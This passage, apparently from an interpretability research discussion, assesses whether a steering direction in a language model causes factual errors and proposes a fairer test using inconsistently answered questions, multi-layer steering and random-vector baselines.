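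The experiments with large effects are those that need the same change every time, which a single direction can plausibly produce. This doesn't settle whether the signal helps to cause errors, because the experiments without clear effects also used weaker probes or very small changes. A fairer test would use questions that a model answers correctly on some attempts and wrongly on others, which shows that it has stored the fact. Researchers could steer at several layers and positions, compare the direction with random vectors that leave the text readable, and count the right answers lost as well as those gained. If the direction still recovered no more right answers than the random vectors, that would be much stronger evidence that the signal only accompanies errors.
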